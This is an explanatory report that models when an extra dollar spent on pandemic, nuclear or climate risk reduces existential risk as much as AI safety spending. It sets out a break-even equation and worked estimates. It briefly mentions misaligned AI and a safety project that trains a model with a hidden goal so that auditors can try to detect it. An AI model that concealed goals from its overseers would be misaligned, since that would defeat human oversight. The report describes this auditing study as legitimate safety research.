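# When work on biological, nuclear or climate risk matches AI safety work: the break-even conditions

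## What is being compared, and what does it mean to break even?

Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. The most discussed causes are pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. People who want to reduce the total risk have limited money and time, so they must choose which causes to fund or work on, and many think AI safety comes first. Work on another risk breaks even with AI safety when an extra dollar or year of work reduces existential risk by the same amount in either field.

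### Existential and global catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines it as any risk that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the lasting, drastic destruction of its potential. Besides extinction, he listed permanent stagnation (people survive but never reach technological maturity), flawed realisation (they reach it in a dismal form that nobody can repair) and subsequent ruination (a mature civilisation later ruins its good prospects).

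Much of the case for nuclear, biological and climate work depends on the part of the definition that goes beyond extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with no return to advanced technology. Another example is extreme climate change that doesn't make extinction more likely but permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

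A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not civilisation recovers. The review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that the term has no single crisp definition. The American statute on GovInfo limits existential risk to human extinction. Its definition of global catastrophic risk, quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, covers events that seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. A permanent collapse with survivors is therefore only a global catastrophe under the statute, but an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

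Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that explains why it matters whether a catastrophe kills everyone or nearly everyone. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He saw a much larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, since only the second war destroys the whole future. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the first war. Bostrom roughly estimated that future at 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, assuming a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. On that figure, cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Greaves points out that the conclusion depends on contested ethics, in particular how much it matters that future people come to exist at all.

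The estimated risk of a global catastrophe can be several times the estimated risk of extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Using a catastrophe figure for one cause and an extinction figure for another can therefore distort the comparison by a factor of three to nine.

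### The four kinds of work

The AI transition is the arrival of AI systems powerful enough to determine how the long-term future goes. The timeline, T, is the number of years until then. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The AI catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that the transition, if it comes, ends in existential catastrophe through misaligned AI.

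AI safety work aims to lower p. One such project is to deliberately train a model with a hidden goal and test whether a separate team of auditors can find it. Biosecurity is work against natural or engineered pandemics. A typical project sequences the genetic material in airport wastewater to detect a new pathogen before hospitals fill. Work on nuclear risk includes private meetings where retired officers from rival states plan how to keep a false alarm from leading to a launch. Climate work mostly aims to cut emissions, and a donor might pay for a pilot plant that makes cement with less carbon dioxide.

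These fields overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, comes from a programme that also covers nuclear war and pandemics. Either an AI funder or a biosecurity funder could fund work on AI-enabled biological risk, the risk that people use AI to cause a pandemic. A comparison has to count this work under the same field throughout.

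### The next dollar and the average dollar

A diamond costs far more than a gallon of water, even though people need water to live. *EA Concept*, an introductory page from effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), uses this old puzzle to explain the difference between average and marginal value. Water is very valuable on average, but where it is plentiful, one more gallon adds little.

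Charitable work behaves similarly if people take the best opportunities first. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives an example in which the average worker in a field produces nearly 10 units of value, but the next recruit would add only 5. The recruit should base their decision on the 5 units they would add. So the problem that deserves the most resources overall may be a poor place for the next dollar.

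As an invented example, suppose one problem carries a 10 per cent existential risk and already receives $1 billion a year, while a smaller one carries a 1 per cent risk and receives $20 million a year. Suppose also that in both fields a 1 per cent rise in spending removes 0.1 per cent of the risk. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| | Larger problem | Smaller problem | Smaller problem with more funding |
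|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly spending | $1 billion | $20 million | $100 million |
| Cost of a 1% rise in spending | $10 million | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Risk removed by that rise | 1 basis point | 0.1 basis points | 0.1 basis points |
| Cost per basis point | $10 million | $2 million | $10 million |

The smaller problem is a tenth the size of the larger one, but the next dollar does five times as much good there. If the smaller problem received $100 million a year in funding and still carried a 1 per cent risk, the two would break even.

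This calculation is a case of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to the EA Forum entry on its history, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grantmaking project that later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version in late 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses that version, with slightly different names, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The three factors are:

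- importance: the good done by solving one per cent of the problem;
- tractability: the percentage of the problem solved when resources rise by one per cent;
- neglectedness: the percentage by which one more dollar raises resources.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. For the larger problem, one per cent of the risk is 10 basis points, tractability is 0.1, and $1 million raises spending by 0.1 per cent, so the product is 0.1 basis points per million dollars. For the smaller problem, the factors are 1, 0.1 and 5, and the product is 0.5 basis points per million dollars.

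80,000 Hours uses scores on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten and the scores are added. It also measures tractability differently, as the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. This difference is a matter of convention. If a 1 per cent rise in spending always removes 0.1 per cent of the risk, doubling spending removes about 7 per cent.

Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. The other two start from things that someone can try to count or forecast, but tractability is a guess about what future work will achieve, and the example assumed it was equal across the two fields. Neglect is not a substitute for estimating it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that diminishing returns within each field do not guarantee that the less crowded field has the better next opportunity. A field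 with $20 million may have used up its few good ideas while a field with $1 billion still has plenty. If someone can estimate directly how much risk a particular grant removes, that estimate is better than multiplying three uncertain factors, and it does not need the assumption of diminishing returns.

The framework's results also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score higher than a broad one, as malaria does against "global health". It would therefore be unfair to compare the most promising part of biosecurity with all of AI safety. The risk and the spending must also belong to the same problem. It would be a mistake, for example, to divide the risk from engineered pandemics by the budget for all infectious disease.

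### Worth less, or worth nothing?

People who favour AI safety make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI makes other work useless, because aligned AI will cure the diseases and settle the conflicts, or misaligned AI will kill everyone and make past successes irrelevant, or the upheaval will be so great that no plan made today survives it. The second, more modest claim is that work on nuclear war or pandemics keeps its value but AI safety is worth more. The break-even question concerns the second claim.

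Showing that AI does not make other work useless does not show that this work is as valuable as AI safety work. A treaty that makes nuclear war less likely may be worth as much as it was ten years ago and still be worth less than a good AI safety grant. Work can also lose much of its value because of AI and still be the better choice. Suppose AI removes 70 per cent of the value of work on the smaller problem in the table. That work began with a fivefold advantage, so it is still 1.5 times as good as work on the larger problem, and it breaks even only when the loss reaches 80 per cent. AI's effect on other work is best treated as a discount, estimated project by project. For some projects, AI may instead increase the value of the work by making the danger worse.

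### Units that do not match

Published figures on these risks come in several units, and many apparent disagreements are failures to convert.

Time causes the most trouble. Some estimates of nuclear or biological risk are yearly, others run to 2100, and RAND (2024), in a report for the US government, assessed six threats over the next 30 years because Congress had asked for that period. The AI catastrophe probability has no period at all: it attaches to an event, whenever that event comes. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives a formula for turning a risk R over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 into a yearly one, on the assumption that every year is equally dangerous:

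yearly risk = 1 − (1 − R)<sup>1/78</sup>

Spread evenly over the years, a 1 per cent risk by 2100 comes to about 0.013 per cent a year, which is 0.39 per cent over 30 years and 0.13 per cent over ten. Suppose that p is 10 per cent and the transition is ten years off. The same estimates then make AI look ten times as dangerous as the other risk if we count that risk up to 2100, and nearly eighty times as dangerous if we count it only up to the transition. Whether only the years before the transition should count is a substantive assumption, and it has to be explicit in the break-even equation. The assumption that the risk is equal each year is also doubtful, most obviously for engineered pathogens, where the technology keeps changing.

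Relative risk reductions can also mislead, because only absolute reductions can be compared directly. A programme that halves a 0.1 per cent risk removes 5 basis points, while one that cuts a 10 per cent risk by a hundredth of its size removes 10.

Dollars and working years do not convert at a fixed rate. The 80,000 Hours scoring table treats a field with $1 million of yearly spending and a field with ten full-time staff as equally crowded, which implies $100,000 per person. But in a field with $1 billion a year and only 2,000 staff, another $100,000 raises the budget by 0.01 per cent, while one more worker raises the workforce by 0.05 per cent. If the field is short of trained people, a career there may be worth several times its salary, which a comparison in dollars will miss.

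### Who has to choose

A private donor with a few thousand dollars gives too little to change how crowded any field is. When returns diminish, *Concave and convex altruism* recommends funding the option with the best marginal returns until another option beats it. A small donor's money runs out before that happens, so the donor can give everything to one cause.

A large foundation reaches the break-even point quickly. Suppose a foundation has $100 million a year to add to the two problems in the table. Its first $66 million or so should go to the smaller problem. By then that problem receives about $86 million a year, and another dollar spent on it does no more good than a dollar spent on the larger one. The crossing comes below $100 million because the spending has also reduced the remaining risk. From there, about 92 cents of each further dollar should go to the larger problem and the rest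 to the smaller one. So the donor and the foundation can agree on every estimate and still act differently, and a foundation that funds several causes has not necessarily rejected the case for any one of them.

People choosing a career cannot split their time so finely, and they bring particular skills. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, a wider gap than the fivefold difference between the two problems above. A virologist and a machine-learning engineer may therefore agree completely about the risks and still be right to take different jobs.

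Governments weigh this choice differently from donors. They answer to citizens who are alive now, so they may have good reason to fund pandemic defences that save enough lives to justify the cost, whatever the effect on existential risk. They also control things that no donor can buy, such as nuclear arsenals, treaties and laboratory rules. A government's cheapest way to reduce risk may be a policy change that needs almost no budget, which would not show up in a ranking by dollars spent.

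## How is the break-even point calculated?

For humanity to have a good long-term future, it has to reach the AI transition without an existential catastrophe from some other cause, and then the transition has to go well. Work on pandemics, nuclear war or climate change raises the chance of reaching the transition, and AI safety work raises the chance that it goes well. The break-even equation derived below is a deliberately simple model made for this report, though most of its parts come from published work.

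### The chance of a good outcome

Let h be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from the non-AI cause. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, so the chance of getting through the T years to the transition is (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>. For small h this is almost exactly exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. With h at 0.1 per cent and T at ten years, both expressions give 99.0 per cent. The transition then goes well with probability 1 − p, so:

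chance of a good outcome = exp(−hT) × (1 − p)

Time affects the first factor in the calculation but not the second. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats nuclear war as a state risk and the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk. Waiting another decade for superintelligent AI adds a decade of exposure to nuclear war, but the AI transition still happens only once.

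The model counts non-AI risk only until the transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* defends this assumption by arguing that, by then, either the catastrophe has already happened or an aligned superintelligence is powerful enough to remove the other dangers. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) reason similarly in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, where they compare AI safety with research on foods, such as mushrooms, that people could still produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. They expect this research to stop being useful once advanced AI arrives, because the AI will either destroy humanity or supply better technology.

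### What an extra dollar buys

Write S<sub>A</sub> for effective spending on AI safety and S<sub>B</sub> for effective spending on the other cause. In each field, a 1 per cent rise in effective spending cuts the risk by k per cent. One more dollar for AI safety raises spending by a fraction 1/S<sub>A</sub>, so it lowers p by p × k<sub>A</sub>/S<sub>A</sub>. This matters only if humanity reaches the transition, so the dollar raises the chance of a good outcome by:

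exp(−hT) × p × k<sub>A</sub>/S<sub>A</sub>

One more dollar for the other cause lowers hT by hT × k<sub>B</sub>/S<sub>B</sub>, which makes humanity more likely to reach the transition. That helps in the long run only if the transition goes well, so the gain is:

exp(−hT) × (1 − p) × hT × k<sub>B</sub>/S<sub>B</sub>

At break-even the two gains are equal. The factor exp(−hT) appears in both and drops out. Rearranging what is left gives the break-even equation:

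p/(1 − p) = hT × ρ, where ρ = (k<sub>B</sub>/S<sub>B</sub>)/(k<sub>A</sub>/S<sub>A</sub>)

The left side is the odds of AI catastrophe. If p is 20 per cent, for example, the odds are one to four, or 0.25. The right side is the pre-transition risk, hT, multiplied by the reduction ratio, ρ. The next dollar does more good in AI safety if the left side is larger, and in the other cause if the right side is larger. The break-even value of p is hTρ/(1 + hTρ).

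### Why the value of the future cancels

Both kinds of work raise the chance of the same future, so any estimate of how many lives that future contains multiplies both gains by the same number. Which gain is larger therefore doesn't depend on whether the estimate is 10<sup>16</sup> lives or far fewer.

How much to spend in total does depend on the value of the future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of life that implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. He concludes that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified if the risk occurs within the next two decades, depending on how effective the spending is. The break-even equation also depends on the effectiveness of spending, but not on a value of life.

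The same cancellation applies to a well-known objection. In a post for the Uehiro Centre, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is high should usually value reducing it less, because a catastrophe avoided now may only be postponed if later centuries are dangerous too. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he also tried models with lasting reductions in risk and with centuries that grow more valuable, and neither change alone made existential risk reduction by far the best use of resources. His argument lowers the value of AI safety and of pandemic work by the same proportion, as long as neither affects the later risks. It may therefore be a reason to give to something else entirely, but it is not a reason to prefer one of them to the other.

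### Why the chance of surviving AI matters

If p is 90 per cent, a world saved from a pandemic is still lost at the transition in nine cases out of ten, so work on pandemics keeps only a tenth of its lasting value. If p is 5 per cent, the work keeps 95 per cent. The equation includes 1 − p to account for this.

*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* derives the same correction for independent risks. To compare careers, it divides the absolute reduction someone could make in each risk by the chance of surviving that risk, and the best career is the one with the highest result. In its example, AI has a 90 per cent chance of ending the world and biological threats have a 10 per cent chance, so the chances of survival are 10 and 90 per cent. To justify working on biological threats, someone must therefore be able to reduce that risk by nine times as many percentage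 points as they could reduce the risk from AI.

Including the factor 1 − p always lowers the break-even p, which favours AI safety, but the effect is small when p is small. If hT × ρ is 0.01, the break-even p is 0.99 per cent with the factor and 1 per cent without it. If hT × ρ is 1.5, the break-even p without the factor would be 150 per cent, so the other cause would be better however dangerous AI was. With the factor, AI safety is better once p is above 60 per cent.

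### The reduction ratio

The reduction ratio is the share of the other risk that the next dollar removes, divided by the share of AI risk it would remove. Suppose AI safety receives $1 billion a year, the other cause receives $100 million, and k is 0.1 in both fields. An extra $1 million raises AI safety spending by 0.1 per cent and removes 0.01 per cent of the AI risk. The same money raises spending on the other cause by 1 per cent and removes 0.1 per cent of that risk. The ratio is therefore 10, but it would be 50 if the other cause were five times as tractable and 1 if it were a tenth as tractable.

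In this calculation, k must measure a share of the risk rather than an absolute reduction. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice*, a looser attempt at this comparison from 2022, suggests defining a person's tractability as the expected fall in the probability of extinction from their work. It then recommends AI for most people if the AI risk is about a hundred times the biological risk, unless their tractability in biology is far higher. This counts the size of the risk twice, because a fall in the probability of extinction is already an absolute reduction.

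Tractability may vary less than people expect. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes as its baseline a problem where doubling the resources solves 10 per cent, or a k of about 0.15. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress, while a single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable. Few problems that people seriously consider lie outside those limits. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that doubling all work on AI safety would avert 3 per cent of the bad scenarios on average, which makes k about 0.04.

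This rule of thumb fails when the work cannot affect a large part of the problem. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 guide to rough estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, expresses doubt that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If a kind of work can affect only a fifth of a risk, and doubling the work removes 10 per cent of that fifth, the doubling removes only 2 per cent of the whole risk.

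The guide also shows how a broad definition can make a cause look better than it is. Suppose a project to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include 100,000 more in a war zone, which makes the problem about a thousand times as important. If an analyst assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, the project now looks at least ten times as good, although the next dollar still pays for the same vaccinations.

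### The break-even grid

The table gives the break-even p for an illustrative h of 0.1 per cent a year. AI safety is the better use of the next dollar when p is above the figure in the cell.

| Years to the AI transition (T) | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 13% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 30 | 2.9% | 23% | 60% |

In the middle cell, T and ρ are both 10. The pre-transition risk is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and multiplying by ρ gives 0.1. The break-even p is therefore 0.1/1.1, or 9.1 per cent.

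The budgets from the previous example can be used to check this answer in dollars. With p at 9.1 per cent, $1 million for AI safety lowers p by 0.01 per cent of its value, or 0.091 basis points. Multiplying by the 99 per cent chance of reaching the transition gives 0.090 basis points. The same $1 million for the other cause lowers hT by 0.1 per cent of its value, or 0.1 basis points. Multiplying by 0.99 and by the 90.9 per cent chance that the transition goes well also gives 0.090 basis points.

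If p is 20 per cent, AI safety is 2.5 times as good as the other cause at the margin, but if p is 5 per cent, the other cause is 1.9 times as good.

Only the product of h, T and ρ matters, so three years with a ratio of 10 gives the same answer as 30 years with a ratio of 1. This makes the table easy to adapt to other values of h, which is useful because 0.1 per cent a year is high for some causes. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over a century at about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. That is roughly 0.001 per cent a year, a hundredth of the figure in the table. At that rate, the ratio would have to be 1,000 to give a break-even p of 9.1 per cent over ten years.

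### Logarithmic returns

The reduction ratio depends on existing spending because returns are assumed to diminish. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of spending produces about the same progress, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves about as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, which costs a hundred times more. The value of the next dollar is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the money already spent.

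A constant k gives almost the same result as strictly logarithmic returns. If k is 0.1, a tenfold increase in spending removes 21 per cent of the risk, compared with 23 per cent under logarithmic returns. The figure is lower because, with a constant k, each increase in spending acts only on the risk that remains. For the same reason, the risk never falls to zero, whereas a logarithmic curve would eventually make it negative.

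Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might take this form. Suppose a field has many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, and the harder ones are no more valuable to solve. If people start with the easy problems, they might solve ten for $1 million, the next ten for $10 million and the next ten for $100 million. Each batch does about as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much.

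He also tested a case in which people cannot tell which problems are easy, so they work on all of them at once. His example has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work would fall to a fifth as total work rises from 200 units to 1,000. In his example, it fell to about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it should have halved but fell only by a factor of 1.4, because the work was split among the few remaining problems. With 200 problems instead of 100, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

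Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown by a roughly constant amount each year while research spending has grown exponentially. This is the pattern expected from logarithmic returns, though he adds that other causes may contribute. He also shows how to measure returns from a field's record. If medical research spending rises by 3 per cent a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade, each 3 per cent rise adds about 0.6 months. Existential risk has no such record because nobody can observe the risk falling from year to year, so k has to come from judgement about particular projects.

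The approximation is weakest in very new fields, which include some of the neglected work that donors hope to find. Cotton-Barratt cites a study which found that the number of leading contributors to a scientific field grew with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If returns follow the square root, the next dollar in a field with a hundredth of another's budget is worth ten times as much, rather than the hundred times that logarithmic returns would imply.

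Early money can also achieve very little. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a COVID vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing by itself because neither sum could supply billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. The commenter describes logarithmic returns as a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem.

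With logarithmic returns, the last dollar also does less good than the average dollar. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that the last dollar of a roughly $100 million research programme on resilient foods would do around a fifth as much good as the average one. Judging a late donation by the programme's average would therefore make it look about five times as good as it is.

### Why the best budget is usually split

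Because the value of the next dollar falls as spending rises, a cause can deserve most of the money without deserving all of it. In the model, the best split of a total budget satisfies:

S<sub>A</sub>/S<sub>B</sub> = (k<sub>A</sub>/k<sub>B</sub>) × p/(1 − p) ÷ hT

Suppose that p is 20 per cent, hT is 1 per cent and the two causes are equally tractable. The right side is 0.25/0.01, or 25, so the other cause should receive $1 for every $25 that goes to AI safety. Of a total of $1.3 billion, $1.25 billion should go to AI safety and $50 million to the other cause. If the other cause has only $20 million, the next dollar should go there, even though AI is by far the larger risk, but if it already has $200 million, the next dollar should go to AI safety. The exact split shifts a little because the risks fall as the two budgets grow, but it almost never gives everything to one cause.

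The size of a field's budget is also evidence about its opportunities. If other funders share a donor's values and spend well, they will already have moved money to the best opportunities, so the next dollar will do about as much good in one field as in another. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* concludes that existing funding does not predict marginal value in that case. Anyone who uses a small S<sub>B</sub> in the equation should check whether k<sub>B</sub> is also small.

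### What the model assumes

The equation treats the risks as independent, so it assumes that a disaster either ends humanity's prospects or has no effect on the AI transition. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a catastrophe leaves survivors with worse values and advanced AI then makes those values permanent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that, before the transition, a war occurs that humanity survives but that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe at the transition by 10 percentage points. Preventing that war would remove about half a percentage point of existential risk that hT does not include. In the ten-year row of the table, where hT is 1 per cent, this would increase the value of preventing war by roughly half.

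If the inputs are uncertain, a person can put average values of p and T into the equation, as long as the uncertainties are independent and hT is small. Someone who thinks T is equally likely to be three years or 30 would use 16.5 years, which gives a break-even p of 14 per cent when ρ is 10. But timelines and AI risk may be linked. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a guess of 50 per cent for the AI risk if superintelligence arrived immediately, falling by about one percentage point with each year of alignment research. A longer timeline would then lower p as well as raise hT, and it may also change how tractable each field is.

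The value of h can vary from year to year because the equation uses only the total risk before the transition. An analyst can estimate each year's risk separately and add the results.

The model also counts all existential catastrophes as equally bad. If an event would destroy only part of humanity's long-term potential, h should be the yearly chance of the event multiplied by the share it would destroy. In one version of their model, Denkenberger and colleagues put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 0.6 per cent a year and, from a small survey of researchers, the average loss at 42 per cent, which gives an h of about 0.25 per cent. In the other version, based on Sandberg's estimates, the figures are about 0.5 per cent and 7 per cent, which give an h of 0.035 per cent. Most of this sevenfold gap in h comes from the different estimates of how much long-term potential a war would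 destroy, since the estimated chances of war are similar.

### Risk that continues after the transition

The assumption that non-AI risk ends at the transition is the easiest one to relax. States with well-aligned AI might still keep nuclear weapons, and people might still be able to make dangerous pathogens. Let q be the total risk of this kind after the transition, added up in the same way as hT. The chance of a good outcome becomes:

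exp(−hT) × (1 − p) × exp(−q)

If today's work on the non-AI cause cuts q by the same percentage as it cuts hT, the derivation runs as before, with hT + q in place of hT:

p/(1 − p) = (hT + q) × ρ

Including q matters most when timelines are short, because hT is then small. Suppose that q is 2 per cent and ρ is 10. With 30 years to the transition, including q raises the break-even p from 23 to 33 per cent. With three years, it raises p from 2.9 to 19 per cent, and most of the value of the non-AI work comes from after the transition.

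This applies only if the work lasts. A stockpile of protective masks may expire and a treaty may lapse, but a safer way of building laboratories may remain in use for decades. If the work is only half as effective against the later risk, q should be halved in the equation, which makes the break-even p about 12 per cent in the three-year case.

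## How much existential risk does a billion dollars remove in each cause?

The break-even equation depends on the size of each risk and the share of it that more money removes. Some researchers and funders have directly guessed how much risk a given amount of money removes. Their guesses range from less than a millionth of a basis point per billion dollars to more than 500 basis points, partly because they cover very different projects, from rebuilding the world's health systems to making a single well-targeted grant.

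### A century of better health systems

For biological risk, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that it would cost about $250 billion to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and maintain them for a century. The estimate uses a World Bank figure of $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for the first five years, then assumes lower maintenance costs with occasional upgrades.

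The World Bank thought the programme would prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied that figure to ordinary bioterrorism and biological warfare too, but assumed the programme would cut existential risk by only 1 per cent, because they thought anyone who built a pathogen capable of ending humanity would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures. They call the 1 per cent figure conservative. The $250 billion cost is a rough estimate.

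The cut is relative, so the amount of risk it removes depends on the size of the risk, which they estimated in three ways. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median estimate was a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural one would. Participants estimated exactly the quantity needed, but nobody had tested their judgement beforehand, and the results were not corrected for who chose to answer.

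Millett and Snyder-Beattie also based an estimate on the risk from laboratory research on dangerous pathogens. In a risk assessment, Gryphon Scientific had estimated a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent that an accident in such research in the United States causes a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of the research. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would become an existential catastrophe, a number they admit is somewhat arbitrary. This gives an existential risk of 0.00016 to 0.008 per cent per century.

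The remaining method extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern holds for the largest attacks, about 14 in a million would kill more than five billion people. With one attack a year and a one in ten chance that a disaster of that size leads to extinction, the risk is 0.014 per cent per century. A similar calculation for war gives 0.005 per cent. Terrorism and war are separate routes to extinction, so the combined risk is about 0.02 per cent.

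The highest of these estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The laboratory and historical methods also leave out technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons, which the paper describes as the main source of future risk. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about one in 30 over the next century, gives a starting risk of roughly 3 per cent. One per cent of that is 3 basis points, and dividing by 250 gives 0.012 basis points per billion dollars. The same calculation with the survey's 2 per cent gives 0.008 basis points.

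### The older AI figure

An older estimate from 80,000 Hours is that spending $100 million a year would remove 1 per cent of the risk from AI. Thirty years of that spending would cost $3 billion. If the risk, p, is 10 per cent, this would remove 10 basis points, or about 3.3 basis points per billion dollars.

On these numbers AI safety looks about 280 times as effective as biosecurity. The larger risk from AI accounts for only a factor of 3.3. The remaining factor of 83 comes from the cost of cutting each risk by 1 per cent, which is $3 billion for AI and $250 billion for biological risk. The $250 billion is the cost of one particular programme, which would bring every country's clinics and veterinary services up to standard. That is worth doing for many reasons, but few people who cared only about preventing extinction would start there.

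Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect that there are far cheaper ways to reduce the extreme risks. They note that the three-person unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, costs less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million in 2017. To match the AI figure, a biosecurity project would have to cut a 3 per cent risk by 1 per cent for about $900 million over the century, or $9 million a year. Treaty work fits that budget, but nobody has shown that spending this much on it would cut the risk by 1 per cent. The equivalent claim for AI safety is also unproven.

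The AI figure also depends on how long the spending has to last. If the transition is ten years away and ten years of spending achieves the same 1 per cent cut, the cost falls to $1 billion and the risk reduction rises to 10 basis points per billion. Shortening the health programme has no similar effect, because ten years of protection costs roughly a tenth as much as a century but also covers roughly a tenth of the risk.

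### What funders hope to buy

Funders need a threshold for deciding which grants to make. The proposed 0.01% Fund would give early funding to projects that could each remove one basis point of existential risk for $100 million to $1 billion, or 1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. Its grantmakers would start from published estimates of the risks, such as Ord's, and then check a quantitative model of each project.

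A project would remove the basis point in the fund's name only if everything went well, so the expected reduction is smaller. A funder's threshold also reflects what it hopes to find, and there may be few projects that meet it, or none. One commenter on the EA Forum guessed that the next $10 billion spent on reducing existential risk might remove one percentage point, or 10 basis points per billion, but that the $90 billion after it would achieve far less per dollar.

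*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) reviews ways to set such a threshold, but the work was already several years old when it appeared in July 2026, so its evidence may not be recent.

### Projects that fail or backfire

A 2023 report by Laura Duffy for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes for donors, makes the chance of failure explicit. Duffy describes 12 hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. For each one she sets the chance that it changes existential risk at all, the chance that any change is for the better, the reduction if it succeeds and the increase if it backfires. The expected reduction is:

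chance of any effect × (chance it is good × reduction − chance it is bad × increase)

Three of her scenarios assume that a successful project removes 1 to 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars, the same range as the 0.01% Fund. If the project has a 20 per cent chance of any effect, and a 55 per cent chance that the effect is good, the expected reduction is 0.3 basis points per billion. Raising the chance of an effect to 90 per cent, and assuming somewhat less harm if the project backfires, gives 1.5. If the effect is also 90 per cent likely to be good, the figure is 3.2. The expected reduction therefore varies about tenfold for the same headline claim, depending on odds that a grant proposal may not mention.

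The expected reduction in existential risk ranges from 0.2 to 567 basis points per billion dollars across the 12 scenarios. Duffy rates each scenario's plausibility by counting the assumptions that favour the project. The five most plausible scenarios give 0.2 to 1.6 basis points, the four she calls possible give 3.2 to 7.2, and the three she considers implausible give 55 or more.

Duffy's ratings rest partly on other people's guesses. Clatterbuck (2024) reports in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that surveys of existential risk researchers typically give 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars for an effective project. Duffy doubts a reduction of 50 to 150 basis points partly because it lies outside that range. Her report therefore works out what the guesses imply once projects can fail, but it adds no independent evidence that the guesses are right. It also treats existential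 risk as a whole and gives no separate figures for AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

### AI and biosecurity in one model

The cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities released in 2023 separates the causes. The user enters a range of values for each input, including a project's cost, its proportional effect on yearly risk and its chances of failing or backfiring. The model runs 150,000 simulations. Each one draws a value from every range, randomly determines whether the project works, and compares the years of human life lived with and without it.

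The sample projects at launch included a portfolio of biosecurity work costing $15 million to $30 million, with a 60 per cent chance of no effect, and an AI safety "megaproject" costing $8 billion to $28 billion, with a 97.3 per cent chance of no effect. If either had an effect, there was a 70 per cent chance it would be good. The model's estimates were 132 years of healthy life per $1,000 for the biosecurity portfolio and 154 for the AI project.

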